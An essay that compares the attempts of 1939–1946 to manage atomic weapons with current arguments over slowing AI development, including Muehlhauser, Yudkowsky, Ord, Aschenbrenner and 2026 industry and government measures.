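The consultants' 1946 ideas came into use only after the American monopoly had ended. People who worry about advanced AI want such ideas to come into use in time, and some hope slower progress would allow that.

Two terms are common in this debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A gradual takeoff is a rise from present AI to far more capable AI that takes years, with visible steps on the way. Those who want a gradual takeoff, or a deliberate slowdown, usually assume that people would spend the additional years on safety. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

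1. People recognise the danger while there is still time.
2. Those who recognise it can influence those who decide.
3. The incentives of those who decide let them act.
4. There is useful work to do before the technology arrives.

The conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise looks likely. If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41 per cent.

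Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, presented a similar argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). According to the argument, visible signals would probably come before human-level AI, because performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly. Leaders who saw the signals would take safety measures that worked. Muehlhauser credited the structure to another researcher, Carl Shulman, and presented it only for the sake of argument. He also asked which historical events could test it, and listed nuclear weapons first.

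### Six attempts

Between 1939 and 1946, scientists and officials made six main attempts to deal with a danger from atomic weapons other than by building them first. The table compares each one with the four premises. The entries are rough judgements made in hindsight.

| Attempt | Danger recognised | Influence | Incentives to act | Useful work to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, 1939 | By a few | Little | No | Yes | Failed |
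| Secrecy, 1940 | By more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly succeeded |
| Ignition check, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| Approach to Stalin, 1944 | By a few | Little | No | Yes | Failed |
| Alternatives to bombing a city, 1945 | By some | Little | No | Yes | Failed |
| International control, 1946 | Widely | Yes | No | Yes | Failed |

Incentives match the result in every row. This is partly circular, since a government's inaction is part of the evidence that it had no incentive to act. The 1946 row is still informative because neither the American nor the Soviet government was willing to go first, even though people around the world recognised the danger and scientists who wanted control had written most of the American proposal. Burja and Lerangis's explanation, that scientists lacked authority, does not account for that refusal.

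Useful work was available every time, even in 1944, when officials could have assigned the planning for international control that they assigned in 1946.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is most doubtful about the first premise. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he starts from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks that people who are with others notice the smoke but are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual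 work a person can, because the signs will always be open to argument.

One of his examples is Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and three years later ran the first reactor. The figure seems to come from Fermi's conversation with Szilard and Rabi about secrecy. Fermi's doubt hardly stopped the research, but it weakened the case for secrecy.

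Ord reports that Fermi and Szilard's disagreement over what counts as conservative came up again at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. People who built AI thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it conservative to assume that progress would be faster. Neither group noticed that the other meant something different by the word.

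In 1941 the MAUD Committee and the National Academy of Sciences told their governments that an atomic bomb would probably work. Their reports served as something like a fire alarm, because officials could then take the bomb seriously without embarrassment. The reports existed because governments had asked experts, some of them sceptical, to spend months checking whether a bomb was feasible. A government could do this for AI too, though a chain reaction is much easier to calculate than the abilities of a future AI system.

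However, a country can recognise that a technology is powerful long before it recognises that its own version is dangerous. Both governments responded to their alarm by building the bomb. The reports described a weapon that an enemy might get first, and nobody studied the danger of an arms race as closely until Bush and Conant wrote their memorandum in 1944.

### Whose interests safety served

Ord lists sixteen people whose actions he thinks had an especially large effect on the bomb's development, though he admits the list is subjective. Most are listed for advancing some country's bomb, delaying it, or deciding how to use it. Only Bohr is listed solely for trying to prevent an arms race, and his plan failed. Ord concludes that the scientists had significant foresight and some notable successes, but did "not obviously" do good on balance.

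Muehlhauser's argument for hope was that selfishness favours reducing AI risk more than it favours acting on climate change. A commenter on his post called this obviously false, because whoever holds back bears the sacrifice alone while the damage falls on everybody. The atomic record suggests that each was right about a different danger. Burning the atmosphere would have killed the people who set off the bomb, so even a selfish general had reason to want the risk calculated. But in an arms race, each country stood to gain by staying ahead, whatever happened to the world as a whole.

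Fear of a rival could also lead worried scientists to start new dangerous work. After Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, American scientists realised that a reactor's radioactive products could poison food supplies. They knew very little about the German project and feared that it had had a working reactor for years. By mid-1943, Ord reports, some of the leading physicists had begun theoretical work on their own weapon of this kind. They chose isotopes that were easy to make and that the body would absorb, and considered how to spread them. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try such an attack.

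Better information about Germany might have prevented this. Ord is not sure that such information would help in general, because people speed up when they learn that a rival is close and slow down when they learn that it is far behind. If the Germans had known in 1942 how much the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their own project.

### The hopeful reading

This history offers three main reasons for hope. Physicists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere three years before anyone could have detonated one. They kept their own results out of print before any law required it, although they were used to publishing openly. Within a year of the Trinity test, the American government offered to put its atomic industry under an international body.

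None of the AI writers discussed here bases an optimistic case on these events. Muehlhauser presented an argument for hope without endorsing it, and that argument cites measures against asteroids and climate change. One optimist in the comments pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons, although more than 10,000 existed. But that restraint came after 1945, when everyone knew what the weapon did, so it is little evidence of how people used the warning they had before the bomb.

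Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, treats Szilard's secrecy as a model for AI companies in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He repeats the story that Fermi's silence about graphite doomed the German project. He wants the companies to protect their methods and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, so that the United States keeps a lead over China. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, such as six extra months of alignment research at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

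The graphite story is weak evidence for this argument, since Bothe's graphite really was useless as a moderator. Fuchs would be a better example, because spies probably saved the Soviet Union two or three years. But Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, a guarded government laboratory, and Aschenbrenner thinks only something like a government project could protect the most advanced AI from a determined foreign state.

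The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, at least twice as long as the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for. During that time, the United States proposed international control on terms that let it keep its bombs until a late stage, and it went on making more. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the technical question of ignition had largely been answered by then and the remaining problem was political. A lead gives a careful developer time for research, but it also gives a rival another reason to catch up.

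In *The Project*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner uses the years from 1939 to 1941 to predict how the US government will respond to AI. He expects it to respond late and clumsily at first, as it did when Fermi waited months for $6,000, and then to act on an enormous scale, with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's predictions for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

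Aschenbrenner also suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies developing AI together, followed by an offer to share the benefits with other countries. But the agreement barred sharing information about the bomb with third parties, which was an obstacle to Bohr's proposed approach to Stalin. An AI alliance on that model could likewise make it harder to negotiate with China.

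### The pessimistic reading

Pessimists can point out that most of the effort went into building the bomb, that the government considered its use only in the last ten weeks, and that international control failed. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser asked whether elites would manage AI well and answered "probably not". He thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that their safety measures would probably be insufficient, and that AI had a more than ten per cent chance of arriving without visible signals.

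*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more political explanation. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that the great threats of the twentieth century went unresolved because governments treated them as threats to the nation instead of to humanity. It also accuses Aschenbrenner of making a race more likely by describing one as inevitable. Belfield's criticism of the race with Germany is similar. Sears's account fits 1944 well, when Bohr described the bomb as a danger to everyone and Churchill saw it as something Britain needed. It fits 1941 less well, because a German bomb would have gravely threatened particular nations.

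The Manhattan Project's budget is the weakest evidence for the pessimistic case. Bethe's first check of ignition took days and cost almost nothing, so spending only a small share of the money on such work does not prove neglect. The inexpensive work the project left undone is stronger evidence. Nobody set up an independent group to repeat the ignition calculation, and nobody had the job of comparing ways to use the bomb until the plants were already producing material for it.

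### An extra year at the beginning or at the end

Extra time could have had very different effects depending on when it came. If Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission a year earlier, in December 1937, physicists would have had about twenty months of peace to study it instead of eight. Since the French refused secrecy in peacetime, laboratories would probably have kept publishing for most of the additional year, and German physicists would have read the results.

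If fission had been discovered when it was but the bomb had taken a year longer to build, the war with Japan would very probably have been over by the time the bomb was ready in July 1946. Truman's advisers would have lost their main reason for using it, and the scientists would have had time to make their case. The delay might have done more for restraint than Szilard's petition did, even if nobody had spent the extra year working on safety. It might also have made international control harder, because people would not have seen what the bomb could do to a city.

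Extra time therefore looks more valuable late than early, because people by then know more about the technology. Aschenbrenner's six months of alignment research would come late. But some preparations must start earlier. He thinks protecting model weights against a foreign state will take years of work on hardware and buildings. Yudkowsky says that only people inside the leading project can tell when advanced AI is near. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi knew how to build it, while most physicists elsewhere had no idea.

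Another drawback of delay is that the technology gets easier to build, as Bohr expected of the bomb. If the United States had waited, several countries might have built a bomb at about the same time, with nobody in a position to propose terms.

### A weapon that works and a device that fails

People often use the atomic bomb as an analogy for AI without saying whether they mean intended or unintended harm. The bomb's designers meant it to destroy cities, but it would have been an accident if a bomb had set fire to the atmosphere.

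| Part of the episode | Source of the harm | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, and the race with Germany | A working bomb in an enemy's hands | Theft or hostile use of powerful AI |
| Deliberation on use | A working bomb in one's own hands | A government's decision to use AI as a weapon |
| Bohr's proposal and the Baruch Plan | Working bombs in several countries | An AI arms race |
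| The ignition question | A bomb that behaves as nobody intended | Misalignment |
| Castle Bravo | A bomb far stronger than predicted | An AI system more capable than its tests indicated |

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a response to the founding of OpenAI, imagines a bomb that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T car, but that would blow up half the planet if the builder made a small mistake. To stop any one country from having a monopoly, the world's elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Giving everyone the design might be a reasonable way to prevent a monopoly, but it is a terrible idea when the danger is an accident.

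Extra time helps prevent hostile use or an arms race only if rivals use it to reach agreement, and the atomic record on that is poor. It can also help prevent misalignment by allowing more research. One developer can do this research without anyone's permission, but cannot make the others careful. The only close precedent for such research is the check on whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which went well.

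The ignition calculation was also an unusually easy case, because everyone involved accepted the same physics and the answer was the one they wanted. Nobody had to give up anything or act on Compton's remark about Nazi slavery. If Bethe had found ignition unlikely but possible, in a summer when Germany seemed to be ahead, the project would have faced a choice like the one AI developers may face. Calculating a Compton constant for AI, as Tegmark proposes, would not settle what to do about the result.

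Ord also mentions the worry that teams in a winner-take-all race will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The race with Germany put little such pressure on the ignition check, because the theorists did it years before there was a bomb to test. Alignment research may take years and compete with other work for the same people and computers. We can learn almost nothing from the atomic bomb about how developers in a race would treat slow and expensive safety work.

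### Where the two cases differ

The first differences Ord lists are that the world is not on the brink of total war and that technologies like AI are not in themselves weapons. In the summer of 1945, every month of delay meant more deaths. A month's delay in AI means losing money, some useful applications and perhaps part of a lead over a rival, so it should be easier to accept. But fear of Germany persuaded American physicists to accept censorship, and competing AI companies have no such common enemy. China could become one, but that would also give them a new reason to hurry.

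AI development is also far less secret. Franck could not take his report to a newspaper, but AI employees can publish their fears, and outsiders can test many of the systems. This makes the first two premises easier to satisfy. The openness may not last, since the leading companies have stopped publishing their main technical advances, and a government project would hide more. Aschenbrenner expects such a project but wants Congress to know about it, whereas most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

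Unlike the bomb, AI models have customers, and companies use the income from each model to build the next. A wartime project can end when the war does, but a profitable industry has investors and users who want it to continue. Competition also discourages companies from taking precautions alone. Aschenbrenner gives the example of security measures that slow research by ten per cent. A company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors, although the country would be better off if every company adopted them. This is again the problem of who goes first, except that here a government could require all the companies to adopt the measures at once.

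AI's greatest advantage over the bomb is that its development produces intermediate systems. The MAUD Committee could not test a small bomb, but AI developers can study each model before they train a stronger one, and a gradual takeoff would give them many chances to do so. They can find mistakes that are harmful but not fatal, which was not possible with the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

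That advantage depends on weaker systems being a good guide to stronger ones. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post warned that rewards, punishments, trade and laws may control AI up to roughly human level and then stop working. Years of success with such methods could make people complacent. The designers of Castle Bravo misjudged its yield even though they had the results of earlier tests.

### Developers and governments in 2026

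In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Szilard's petition had 70 signers and never reached Truman, whereas this one was public from the start. It was also more modest, because its signers asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace, and the leaders of several companies made commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News'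 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and the company was moving dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow. By contrast, when the Manhattan Project ran into trouble, its managers spent more money to stay on schedule. Still, six weeks is short, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days before the announcement, so any longer pause will now matter to public investors too.

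Governments have asked for much less than the United States proposed in 1946. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it is voluntary and has no penalties or supervising agency, and Amodei himself now argues that only a law can make every company comply. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies did agree to hire auditors by the end of December and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by the end of January 2027. Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. This is closer to what Bohr wanted than anything Roosevelt tried, though it is only the first step Bohr had in mind. ChinaTalk's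 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States may not need an agreement with China before it regulates. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy, so the lead might shrink less than people fear. The Soviet Union also copied American work, but would probably have built a bomb a few years later without its spies, so this effect could make a temporary pause feasible, but not an indefinite one.
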